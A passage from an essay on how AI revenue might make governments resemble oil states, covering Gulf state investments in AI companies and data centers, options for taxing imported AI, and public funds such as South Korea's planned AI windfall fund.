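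If every large economy relied on AI instead of human workers, people who fell out with their government would have fewer places to go. A Kuwaiti doctor can move to London partly because British hospitals need doctors. With AI doing such work, foreign governments would have less economic reason to admit people like her, and their voters might have less power to demand help for dissidents abroad. Rulers would also depend less on foreign workers, whom their home governments can withdraw, as the Philippines did from Kuwait in 2018.

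This also limits what we can predict from the statistics on oil. They compare oil states with other countries in a world where most large economies ran on taxes and labor. Andersen and Ross found that oil states fell behind in democracy after 1980 because other autocracies became democratic more often. If those autocracies had also had oil, that wave of democratization might not have happened. Studies that compare countries with and without oil can't measure an effect that reaches all of them.

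Few countries can make advanced chips, so a government that wanted to replace its workers with AI might still need good relations with the United States, Taiwan or South Korea. That could limit its rulers, but it would give power to foreign governments and companies, not to the country's own citizens.

### Gulf oil money in AI

The Gulf monarchies are the most likely places for an AI-funded state to resemble an oil state, because many of the owners would be the same. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to state bodies. Blake (2026), in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*, reports that Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain on November 1, for about $2.6 billion in cash and some of its own AI assets. The Public Investment Fund, which the crown prince chairs, kept the other 51 percent. Later that month the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide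 up to $667 million to Humain, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

State-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates are building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, which provide 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the total, were complete by early December. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). The war with Iran did not stop these projects. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the companies behind the Abu Dhabi campus took measures to protect their staff at the height of the war.

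Gulf funds are also buying AI assets abroad. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) covers the plans of MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The Kuwait Investment Authority, which manages Kuwait's savings, is an anchor investor in a $10 billion AI infrastructure company, according to Zawya's *KKR launches $10bln AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra*.

The owner of a data center does not necessarily earn most of the profit from AI. Humain's latest expansion with Nvidia adds 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In a deal like this, Nvidia profits from the chips and the customer may profit from the AI service, while Humain earns something closer to rent on a building.

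Selling cheap electricity to data centers would not replace oil income. If data centers drew 6 gigawatts constantly and paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would bring in about $2.6 billion a year. The Saudi government received roughly $164 billion from Aramco in income taxes and dividends in 2025. To fund itself from AI, the government would need large stakes in the companies that earn the rent from AI, or AI companies of its own that could compete with them.

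For now, these investments mostly turn one kind of state wealth into another. If they succeed, Gulf rulers could stay in power as oil income declines without coming to depend on taxpayers. They could also replace some of the foreigners who do most of the private-sector work, but that would not give citizens more influence.

### AI taxes and public funds

Ordinary company taxes can miss most of the profit from imported AI. If a foreign company sells $100 of AI services in Britain, spends $25 on running them, and pays its parent abroad a $70 license fee, it has $5 of taxable profit left. Britain's 25 percent company tax would raise $1.25. A 10 percent levy on its sales would raise $10, and a 30 percent *withholding tax* on the license fee, which Britain would collect before the money left, would raise $21. Wossnig's simulation gives a similar ranking. The levy raised 3.7 percent of output and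 the withholding tax 4 percent, while a tax on robots raised only 1.5 percent because most of the rent came from AI software. But treaties cap many withholding taxes, and the United States has objected to levies on digital sales.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. The companies that run the computers would check the count, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI. The tax would be a percentage of the bill rather than a fixed charge per token. Token prices have fallen so quickly that a fixed charge would soon exceed the price unless the government kept cutting it, and AI companies can lower the count by changing how they divide text into tokens. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, which would probably include most AI that replaces workers. The tax could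 supplement a government's other revenue, but it would be unlikely to replace taxes on wages.

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how productive AI would have to become to fund payments worth 11 percent of American GDP. AI would need to be about five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it can do if the public received 15 percent of the income from AI, but only 3.2 times as productive if the public received 33 percent. A larger public share would therefore make the payments affordable sooner, but it would have the political drawback of giving the government more money that it did not have to collect from its people.

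Paying the money out directly reduces this danger. In Wossnig's simulation, the government gave the withholding tax back to residents in equal amounts, which produced the lowest inequality among the options tested and left nothing extra in the treasury. But the money still passes through officials, who can cut the payments. Alaska's dividend worked much the same way until a governor vetoed half of it.

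*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public fund that would receive part of a levy on automation. Companies that received major public research grants, computing or contracts would also give the fund 1 to 5 percent of their equity. The fund would pay for citizens' dividends, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. Another part of the levy would reduce payroll taxes. That would make people cheaper to hire, which could protect their jobs, but it would also make the government less reliant on taxing their work. The proposal is only a design so far, and it would raise the same question as any oil fund about who could stop a government from changing the rules.

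The history of oil states supports setting the rules before the money becomes large. Norway, for example, claimed its offshore oil six years before the Ekofisk discovery. Wossnig finds that each delay in taxing wealth makes inequality harder to reverse. But an early law is not enough unless someone can defend it later. Chad's law lasted only until the World Bank lost its leverage, and Guyana's parliament loosened its withdrawal formula just over two years after adopting it.

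South Korea is already making these choices as its windfall arrives. Its government plans a "future response fund" to pay for large AI and chip projects and to help young people with housing, jobs and new businesses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. Jun reports that the fund could reach 212.3 trillion won, about half the country's annual tax revenue. Norway's fund limits favoritism by investing only abroad. If South Korea spends the money at home, its main protection against favoritism will be a parliament that votes on each withdrawal and can see which projects and companies receive the money.
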